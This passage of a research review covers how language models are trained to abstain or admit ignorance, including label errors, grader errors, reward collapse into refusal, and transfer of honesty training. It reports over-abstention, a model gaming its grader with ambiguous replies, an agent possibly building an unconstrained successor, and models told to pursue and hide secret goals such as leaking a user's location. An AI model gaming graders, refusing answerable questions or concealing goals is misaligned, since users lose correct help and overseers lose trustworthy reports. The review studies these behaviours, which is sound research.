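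The random handovers also become less frequent only slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before), mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion. The theorem describes what happens eventually, and a practical version would need a different schedule.

### What each guarantee requires

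| Approach | Sign of an unfamiliar situation | Response | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK | The remaining rules disagree | Admit ignorance and observe the answer | The true rule is in the set |
| Asking by distance | The mentor hasn't chosen this action anywhere nearby | Ask the mentor | Nearby states carry similar risks |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimism | A plausible model predicts disaster | Choose the best worst case, or ask | The true world is among the models |
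| Golden Handcuffs | A short program can single out this moment | Avoid the action, or hand over | A prior that no computer can calculate exactly |

The last three approaches also need a good mentor. The performance of an agent that asks by distance is measured against its mentor's, so if the mentor sometimes crashes, the agent may too. Golden Handcuffs requires the mentor to know a safe action, but not to recognize every dangerous one. However, the mentor has to find that safe action in a situation the agent created, which the mentor might never have got into. In all three models the mentor can respond within a single step, but a real person might need ten seconds to understand a situation in which a car has only two seconds to act.

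If the similarity measure places a dangerous state close to a safe one, the agent carries on without asking for help. If it exaggerates small differences, the agent asks all the time. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Golden Handcuffs needs no such measure because its prior covers every kind of novelty that a program can detect. For the same reason, no computer can run it exactly, and it reacts to novelty that doesn't matter. For example, a very short program can stop at step 1,000,000, so an agent with a large enough L would hand over to a mentor at that step for no other reason. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't produce a result that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors' abilities. They also note that the agent might build a successor without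 the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over might be unable to stop that successor.

### Tests with language models

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, explores sensibly when gathering information carries a penalty. Their method estimates the relevant probabilities separately and puts them in the model's prompt.

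The simplest test has three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The model can check a box before making its final choice, but each check multiplies the prize by a discount, such as 0.8. The best policy is to choose a box immediately if its probability of holding the prize exceeds the discount, and otherwise to check the most likely one.

| Probabilities in the prompt | Reasoning before acting | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
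|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The best policy earned 0.649. A model that doesn't know the probabilities can follow this policy only by luck, so the most useful comparison is between the last two rows. The model had the same information in both, but could use it only if it reasoned first.

The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks. On trivia questions, the model could answer from memory or look up a passage, which reduced its reward. Its stated confidence was far too high, but rescaling it using separate questions cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Adding the rescaled confidence to the prompt raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

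In a programming task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could run small tests first, or guess the format from the file's name and run its code straight away. Ding and colleagues trained one version by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward alone. This improved the reward but didn't teach the model when to explore: it always ran a test first, even when a test reduced the reward more than running the code did. A second version also received format probabilities from a small predictor trained on file names. It adapted to how much each action reduced the reward, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first version.

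These experiments support one part of the theory, that a model can weigh an estimate of its own ignorance against the downside of finding out more. They don't test safe exploration, because the worst outcome is a reward of zero on one task, each task starts afresh, and the model has no mentor to ask. The estimates also come from examples similar to the test cases. The file-name predictor gives probabilities for any name, even one unlike all those it has seen, and its output doesn't indicate that the name is unfamiliar.

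## How measurement errors enter training

When training uses state-dependent targets, the developer computes each target from an estimate of s(x), so an error in the estimate becomes an error in what the model learns. A false "known" label can train the model to act as if it has knowledge it lacks, like an exploring agent that mistakes a dangerous ramp for a familiar one and drives on. A false "unknown" label can train it to act as if it lacks knowledge it has, like an agent that mistakes a familiar ramp for a new one and asks for help it doesn't need.

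### What each error teaches

Suppose a model names Galle in only 5% of its replies to the Neptune question, but does so once in ten samples, and the developer takes one correct reply as enough to show that the model knows the answer. The training target is then "Galle", which rewards the model for stating a lucky guess as fact. One such example might just teach the model the answer, but many of them teach it to guess. Becker and colleagues saw this in their biography experiments, where training on replies that contained claims the model didn't know made refusals rare.

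When a fact the model knows is wrongly labeled "unknown", training meant to teach honesty teaches the model to deny knowing it. Model A names Galle nine times out of ten, but a developer who requires ten out of ten will label the answer unknown and train the model to say "I don't know".

Some unlearning methods, which try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model, apply such labels on purpose. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested one that trains a model to say "I don't know" when asked about hazardous biology. The model refused many open questions but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so the training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

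In another test, they first disrupted the model's internal representations of the material, which did remove much of the knowledge, and then trained it to refuse. It refused 63% of the questions, but stood by only about 41% of those refusals when asked a follow-up question. Even though "I don't know" was roughly true here, the model seems to have learned to say it about a topic rather than to check its own knowledge. False labels in honesty training should do less damage, because they are scattered among correct ones, whereas unlearning applies the refusal to a whole topic.

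### Errors from ten samples

If a model is right with probability p and its replies are independent, the chance that a question gets the label "known" under the two extreme rules is:

- One correct reply in ten is enough: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰
- All ten replies must be correct: p¹⁰

The table adds two rules in between.

| Chance that a reply is right | "Known" if at least one is correct | At least five | At least eight | All ten |
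|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| 20% | 89% | 3% | <1% | <1% |
| 50% | >99% | 62% | 5% | <1% |
| 80% | >99% | >99% | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | >99% | >99% | 93% | 35% |

Whether a label is wrong depends on the confidence threshold the developer wants. If the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, the one-correct rule gives a false "known" label to 40% of the questions the model gets right 5% of the time, and the all-ten rule gives a false "unknown" label to 65% of the questions the model gets right 90% of the time.

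Among 1,000 questions, 600 of the first sort and 400 of the second, the one-correct rule produces about 641 "known" labels, of which 241 are false. The all-ten rule produces about 861 "unknown" labels, of which 261 are false. Requiring five correct replies would label nearly all the questions correctly, but only because this example has no questions between the two sorts. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 40% of the questions were "maybe known" or "weakly known".

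Taking more samples per question makes a middle threshold more accurate but makes the extreme rules less accurate. With 30 samples, a rule that requires only one correct answer will label a question "known" 79% of the time, even if the model answers it correctly only 5% of the time. A rule that requires every answer to be correct will label a question "unknown" 96% of the time, even if the model answers it correctly 90% of the time.

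With very few samples, even the one-correct rule can be too strict. A model that is right 20% of the time has a 41% chance of giving no correct reply in four attempts, but only a 17% chance in eight. In *KARL*, Gao and colleagues applied the rule during reinforcement learning and tested different numbers of replies per question. With four replies, the trained model answered 32.2% of test questions correctly and abstained on 56.8%. With eight, it answered 42.7% correctly and abstained on 40.6%, though its wrong answers also rose from about 12% to 17%. Sixteen replies brought no further improvement.

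### Discarding doubtful questions

A developer can also leave out questions whose labels are likely to be wrong. *Purging the Gray Zone* tests this with a method called GeoDe. The researchers had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions and fitted a linear probe to predict which answers were correct. They applied the probe to the remaining training questions and kept the quarter farthest from its boundary, where it predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model to answer the kept questions on the "known" side of the boundary and say "I don't know" to those on the other side.

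Known and unknown questions overlap heavily near the boundary. When the researchers sorted questions into ten equal groups by distance from the boundary, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6, close to chance, and its predictions improved with distance.

The trained models were scored on reliability, the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering questions that the original model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. In this version of R-Tuning, "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question that the original model got wrong. The training data didn't include NQ, a set of search queries.

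| Training data | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, NQ | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning: labels from the model's answers | 74.4 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Labels from the probe, nothing discarded | 75.7 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | – | – | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 61.6 |

GeoDe beat R-Tuning in all four comparisons, but the source of the gain varied. For Llama on NQ, the probe's labels alone accounted for 3.8 of the 5.3 points. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the probe's labels alone did worse than R-Tuning, and GeoDe came out ahead only after discarding questions near the boundary. When Qwen trained on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary instead of the farthest quarter, its TriviaQA score fell from 77.6 to 73.2. That is a small loss for such unreliable labels, so bad labels can't account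 for most of the remaining errors.

Discarding doubtful questions leaves the model without targets for the questions where the choice of threshold matters most. If a model gets a question right half the time, its answers have a 0.2% chance of being all right or all wrong in ten attempts, so the question almost never passes the filter. A developer who wants answers above 50% confidence and one who wants them above 90% would therefore end up with much the same training data, which wouldn't determine the threshold the model learns. The filter may also remove useful examples, since Gekhman and colleagues got their highest accuracy by training on "maybe known" questions. GeoDe's test sets include hard questions, but the paper doesn't score them separately.

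A filter may also catch one kind of error better than the other. *AutoRefine* (2026) flipped a quarter of the labels on a set of code changes, then used a language model to set aside suspect labels. The share of false labels fell only from 24.9% to 20.4%. The model set aside 13 of the 24 false "fail" labels but only 3 of the 22 false "pass" labels. Its prompt favored keeping good changes, so a different prompt could change this result. But a filter for knowledge labels with a similar bias would miss most of the lucky guesses.

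### Labels that go out of date

Labels fixed before training go out of date as the model learns some answers and forgets others.

Besides this "dynamic conflict", *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* attributes over-abstention to "static conflict", where questions with similar internal representations have opposite labels. A model might know who first identified Neptune but not who discovered its moon Triton. Training it to answer one question and refuse the other pushes similar activations in opposite directions, and the model may learn to refuse both. The paper reports that basic refusal training lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on NQ.

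The paper's remedy, CRaFT, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers correctly and confidently, and measure how its accuracy on all the questions changes.
2. Discard "unknown" questions on which the copy has improved, since their labels are likely to go out of date.
3. Of the remaining questions, keep the "known" ones with the most consistent answers and the "unknown" ones with the least consistent answers.

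The table shows results for Llama3-8B, with refusals calculated from the other two figures.

| Training | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Refused | Exam questions: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Basic refusal training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| CRaFT without step 2 | 49.1% | 18.0% | 32.9% | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% |
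| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

On the paper's own score, which deducts about two points for each wrong answer, CRaFT beat basic training by 21.5 to 18.8 on TriviaQA and 34.0 to 20.4 on the exam questions. The gain came from fewer errors, not from less over-abstention. CRaFT refused more questions than basic training on both tests and answered fewer correctly. Step 2 was supposed to prevent needless refusals, but it increased refusals.

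One likely reason is that all these versions were trained on four refusals for every answer, so other refusals replaced the discarded ones. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, right and wrong answers both became more common as the share of "known" examples in the training data grew. There is therefore good evidence that labels go out of date, but only weak evidence that this is a main cause of over-abstention.

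Step 3 can also leave errors uncorrected. A model that answers "Le Verrier" every time is consistently wrong, so CRaFT would tend to leave the question out, and the model would not learn to doubt that answer.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) isolates the effect of an outdated measurement in a reinforcement learning experiment. A model solving logic puzzles could bluff for a small guaranteed reward or attempt an honest answer with supporting work for a chance at a larger one. In one version, a program checked each attempt. In the other, attempts earned the larger reward at random, at the original model's success rate, so the expected rewards in the two versions were the same at the start. When honest attempts were initially worth slightly less on average than bluffs, the share of honest answers dipped in all four checked runs but ended at 68–85%, while all four random runs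 collapsed into bluffing. The model's attempts improved with practice, but only the checked reward reflected this.

### Graders that make mistakes

Labels and rewards also inherit the grader's errors. If a grader accepts a share g of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model that is right with probability p appears to be right with probability:

q = f + (g − f)p

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In mathematics, programs that compare answers with a reference rarely accept wrong ones but reject 7–14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35–58% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Language models used as graders tend to be too lenient. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers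 to math problems.

If a grader marks 14% of correct answers wrong, model A appears to be right 77% of the time instead of 90%, and its chance of passing an eight-out-of-ten test falls from 93% to 60%. Under the one-correct rule, a lenient grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers has a 40% chance of crediting model B with knowing about Neptune, although model B never names Galle. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but graders often repeat the same mistake. If model A always writes "J. G. Galle" and the grader accepts only the full name, all ten replies fail, and taking more samples doesn't help.

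When the developer uses a penalty instead of labels, grader error shifts the threshold. With a stated threshold t, the model earns the most by answering when q > t, which means:

p > (t − f)/(g − f)

For t = 0.75, a grader that misses 14% of correct answers raises the real threshold to 0.87. A grader that accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones lowers it to 0.64. If the grader misses more than a quarter of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the best policy is never to answer, however confident the model is. The science graders in the survey would have had this effect.

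Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, the grader also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a grader systematically rejects correct answers, the harm falls between these extremes. Correcting those grades raised one model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

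Gao and colleagues found an exploitable error in abstention training. When a language model graded replies as correct, wrong or abstaining, the trained model began writing ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they included the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers therefore used a fixed list of phrases to detect abstentions and sent only the remaining replies to the grader.

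Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the feedback available during such training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so a developer needs outside information. Their experiments show that independently checking a sample of answers can reduce accepted errors and increase correct responses.

### Estimates tied to one prompt

Even a perfect grader measures only how the model responds to one wording of a question. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) separates facts that a model can supply under every wording from those it can supply under only some, and counts both as known. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes a similar distinction. A developer who tests only one wording will label many of the facts that depend on wording "unknown". *Know2Guess* (2026) adds that results from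 a single prompt mix what a model knows with how well it follows instructions, and compares a standard prompt with three others, including one that forces an answer.

Testing many wordings and accepting any success has the opposite risk. The fact may well be in the weights, but a user who words the question differently will get a wrong answer. The model's average accuracy over the wordings people are likely to use is more useful for training.

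### Rewards that favor silence

A model can also learn to deny its knowledge even when every grade is correct. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in TruthRL, with correct answers fixed at 1 and wrong ones at −1. When abstaining also earned −1, the models answered almost everything. With an abstention reward of −0.9, a model should abstain only when its chance of being correct is below 0.05, but the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, up to 0 (a threshold of 0.5), made little additional difference.

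The way the training compares replies probably explains this. Gao and colleagues found that most groups of replies from which a model learns when to abstain contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Because the method divides each reply's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, abstaining in such a group gets the same boost whether its reward is 0.1 points or 1 point higher than that of a wrong answer.

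Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a collapse that doesn't depend on this division. Suppose half the training questions are easy for the model (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.2). With t = 0.75, answering an easy question earns 0.6 points on average and answering a hard one loses 2.2. Until the model learns to treat them differently, answering loses 0.8 points on average, so training makes the model less likely to answer either kind.

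Recovery is then difficult because the training signal for the decision to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. When P is 0.001, this product is also about 0.001. A common safeguard, penalizing drift from the original model, weakens by the same factor.

Che and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, so those rewards had caused the drop. A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering, and took more than 6,000 steps to start answering most of these questions again. The average reward rises toward zero as the model stops answering,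 so a developer who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

Their remedy is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to apply the threshold afterwards. This raised the share of questions the smaller model answered from 47% to 78–81%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The collapse happens only if answering every question in the training set loses points, and the researchers built their set that way. Too many easy questions cause the opposite problem. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of test questions and answered 51% wrongly.

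### How errors pass into the model

An error in a supervised label stays in the dataset, so the model trains on it in every pass. Random errors partly cancel across similar questions, but a biased rule produces errors in the same direction. If a developer judges each question by a single reply, 10% of the questions that a model gets right 90% of the time will be falsely labeled "unknown", compared with 65% under the all-ten rule. A model that learns the more common target will answer such questions under the single-reply rule and refuse them under the all-ten rule, even though a single reply is the cruder measurement.

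Training with rewards measures the current model again at each step, which averages out random errors and avoids outdated labels. But the model can find and exploit the grader's systematic errors, which it can't do with a fixed dataset. A linear probe is too simple to memorize every lucky guess in its training labels, so it can smooth out random errors. It still reproduces systematic errors, and the mixed results for unfiltered probe labels suggest that smoothing alone doesn't reliably help.

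| Source of error | Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful labels | Keep only questions far from the probe's boundary | Reliability 2.6–5.3 points higher than with R-Tuning on TriviaQA and NQ |
| Outdated labels | Drop questions the model is learning to answer | Fewer wrong answers, but more refusals |
| Too few replies per question | Sample eight instead of four | Right answers up from 32% to 43%; wrong ones up from 12% to 17% |
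| Rejected correct answers | Repair the grades | Final score up from 51.8 to 54.5 |
| Accepted wrong answers | Check a sample independently | Fewer accepted errors and more correct responses |
| Rewards that favor silence | Train a confidence report and apply the threshold later | Questions answered up from 47% to 78–81% |

### Needless questions and missed handovers

The same errors affect decisions to seek help. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates what a model knows from the agreement or accuracy of repeated samples, and uses that estimate to decide when the model should call a tool. A false "unknown" label then leads to a needless search, and a false "known" label leads to a wrong answer from memory.

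In handovers, overestimating the system's chance of being right can cause a much larger loss than underestimating it. In the earlier example, a wrong decision has a loss of 100, asking has a loss of 5 and the human is right 95% of the time, so the system should ask when its chance of being right is below 90%. If it is right 95% of the time but estimates 85%, it asks needlessly, and the expected loss rises from 5 to 10. If it is right 70% of the time but estimates 92%, it acts when it should have asked, and the expected loss rises from 10 to 30.

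With clarifying questions, the effects are reversed. A model learns to ask needless questions if a second reading is wrongly counted as one it can answer, and to guess what the user meant if a reading it can answer is missed. The user can usually correct either misunderstanding in the next message, but an exploring robot that wrongly treats a steep ramp as familiar may not be able to try again.

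## Whether the trained behavior generalizes

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn the wrong rule. Suppose training teaches model B to say "I don't know" to the Neptune question and thousands of others it would have got wrong. The model may have learned to check whether it can recall an answer, or it may have learned that it should usually refuse questions about minor historical figures and exact dates. Both rules work well on ordinary test questions, because the questions that look hard are mostly the ones the model can't answer. They lead to different behavior only when the model knows an obscure fact or doesn't know a famous one. Feedback on behavior can't distinguish the two rules if they agree throughout training, as with the two goals in Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

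### Separating knowledge from the look of the question

A developer could tell the explanations apart by keeping the question fixed and changing what the model knows. For example, they could teach model B that Galle identified Neptune and then ask again. The model should now answer if it checks its recall, but still refuse if it goes by how the question looks. Park and colleagues' experiment with invented events came close to this test, but their model claimed to know so few answers that the result is weak.

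Another test is to train one model on labels made for a different model. If the labels mainly teach which questions look hard, another model's labels should work almost as well as the model's own. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models of the same size, Mistral and Baichuan. The refusal rates below are derived from the paper's figures. "Truthful" replies are correct answers plus refusals of questions that Llama doesn't know the answer to.

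| Labels made for | Refuses questions it doesn't know | Refuses questions it knows | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 84% | 43% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 92% | 61% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan | 97% | 81% | 61.9% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own labels. But the datasets labeled for Mistral and Baichuan also contained more "I don't know" targets, so Llama learned to refuse more questions, both known and unknown. The measure d′, which Park and colleagues used, corrects for this. It is about 1.2 when Llama is trained on its own labels, 1.1 with Mistral's and 1.0 with Baichuan's, so the other models' labels taught Llama to separate known from unknown questions almost as well. This fits the surface explanation, but it would also happen if the three models know much the same facts, because Llama's own knowledge would then predict the other models' labels.

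Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. Over all the questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage. To remove this overlap, the researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%, but had no advantage in math.

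The models therefore have a little private information about which facts they know. In math, the probes seem to detect something available to any model, such as how hard the problem is. This weakens an argument in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), where a probe trained on one set of math problems also worked well on another. The paper cites this as evidence that the probe doesn't rely on surface cues specific to one dataset, but a probe that detected general difficulty would transfer just as well.

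### Changing a model's confidence

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their confidence. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and recorded how much probability each model gave its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

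The researchers then changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while keeping the questions the same. They calculated the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added this difference to its activations, or subtracted it, as the model read 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could.

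The wording of the questions can't explain this change. However, the researchers had sorted the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so what they added may partly represent the choice to abstain, not just the confidence behind it. The experiment also changed the model's confidence without changing what it knew, and used general-purpose models rather than ones trained on state-dependent targets.

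A model can also be confidently wrong, and refusal training has trouble with those cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers into two groups. In one, the model has a strong but misleading association, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. In the other, it has no relevant association and picks something plausible. To sort the answers, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name in the question and measured how much its prediction changed.

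In Llama-3-8B, detectors could identify the unfounded guesses (AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93) but did much worse on the misleading associations (0.48 to 0.69). Similarly, a model trained to refuse the unfounded guesses refused 82% of them, while one trained to refuse the misleading associations refused only 33%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. By this account, model B could learn to refuse when it recalls no astronomer, but a model that links Neptune firmly with Le Verrier would keep naming him. Such errors are more common for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about more often.

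### New topics and new prompts

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on trivia questions and then tested it on search queries. The share of truthful replies was 69.9%, compared with 61.5% when they only prompted the original model to admit ignorance. This gain is limited evidence of transfer, because Llama didn't know the answers to 75.4% of the queries and would have scored higher by refusing every one. On questions about invented creatures and objects, the trained model refused 98%, but the original model had already refused 92% with the prompt alone.

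Terven and colleagues' selector and GeoDe also did worse on search queries than on trivia.

Changing the prompt can eliminate the trained behavior. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

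### Other kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They cover six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer has changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
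- The user's intention is unclear.

Only the third depends on the particular model, so AbstentionBench mostly tests whether abstention extends to questions that no model should answer outright. It is a weaker test of whether models can detect gaps in their own knowledge. Any reply that withholds a definite answer counts as abstaining, including a request for clarification.

The 20 models, from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, did well on questions whose answers nobody knows and struggled with the other kinds. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) similarly found in newer experiments that going from 4 to 14 billion parameters changed F1 by less than 3 points for several training methods. It attributes this partly to noisy labels in AbstentionBench, which make methods look more alike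 than they are, and partly to training data mattering more than size.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in math and science, the subjects it emphasizes. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They frequently expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. GPT-5 mini's high score in Ren and colleagues' test suggests that reasoning models don't have to lose the ability to abstain.

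Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model through successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences improved abstention in most situations, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a detail. They suggest that the training data contained too few such examples.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. One example with a positive influence was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, paired with a target reply that the number couldn't be provided. One with a negative influence was a muddled question about two pieces of music, paired with a confident answer.

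The researchers retrained four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after changing 2.5% of the data. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Keeping their questions but replacing the replies with abstentions clearly increased abstention, and did so more than making the same change to random examples.

The improvement was also narrow. Luo and colleagues had chosen which examples to rewrite by their influence on questions with unknown answers and false premises, and abstention rose most on those questions. It rose much less on matters of opinion and on questions whose context lacked a detail needed to answer them. Rewriting randomly chosen examples instead spread the gains more evenly. A developer who wants a model to abstain in several situations should therefore include training examples of each.

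### Invented and rare concepts

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on 62,411 concepts that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to make terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens.

A model's behavior often depends on what someone asks about a concept. The table shows how often models gave information about invented terms instead of abstaining.

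| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |

This test keeps the model's knowledge fixed and changes the question, the reverse of the earlier test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, nearly always recognized that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but it explained the term's meaning about a third of the time when the question presupposed that the term was real. Such questions seem to keep the model from using what it knows. The reasoning models made up more than most ordinary ones, but GPT-OSS did better with more reasoning, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

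Some models that did well were simply more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models abstained most reliably on invented concepts, but also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

No model can know an invented concept, so "I don't know it" is the right answer for every model. To check whether the results extend to real gaps in knowledge, Jung and Gonen repeated the test with real concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real ones, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. The benchmark can therefore help predict how models treat unfamiliar topics. Chatbots that search the web before answering often avoid mistakes on such topics, though a search for a rare term may still return a few misleading results.

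### Why a model may answer despite a warning signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the decision to answer forms inside a model. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. The researchers compared the best score for a token that begins an answer with the best score for one that begins an abstention:

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

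A model nearly always answers if the margin is positive and abstains if it is negative. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, the margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. On those questions, the warning signal lowered the margin but not enough to make it negative.

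The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could trace where it came from. They found that typically about 5% of the components had the most effect on the decision. Those that favor answering generally act in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining act later, when the margin is often already too high to reverse. Multiplying the output of the components that favor answering by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the researchers multiplied the output of those that favor abstaining by as much as 1,000.

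Nguyen and colleagues made better use of the same signals by training a small separate network to decide from these components' contributions whether the model should abstain. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. A network given the contributions of randomly chosen components brought no improvement. On two datasets it was not trained on, the first network still made more correct decisions than the models did alone, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

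*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states indicate that a problem has no solution but whose answers don't. In both studies, though, no model could answer the questions from what it is given, so the signal may come from recognizing a type of question. Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as model B's guesses about Neptune, so their explanation may not apply to those.

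### From admitting mistakes to revealing hidden goals

The widest transfer comes from training a model to admit false statements. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) introduced self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 factual questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the target reply is honest. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the honest replies, so the model learned to make mistakes half the time as well as to admit them.

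They then gave the trained model tasks with a secret goal, such as tutoring a user while getting them to reveal their email address, or planning a trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. They instructed it never to reveal the goal. When they later asked whether it had a secret goal, its answers identified the cases with one almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 out of 1. The original model always denied having one and scored 0. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret goal.

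In a further experiment, Li and colleagues directly compared input-based and state-dependent targets, using hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version, the target replies followed the facts, calling the model's usual answer false and the correct answer true. In the other, they followed the model's apparent beliefs and did the reverse. The fact-based version lost most of the transfer to secret goals, while the belief-based version kept much of it.

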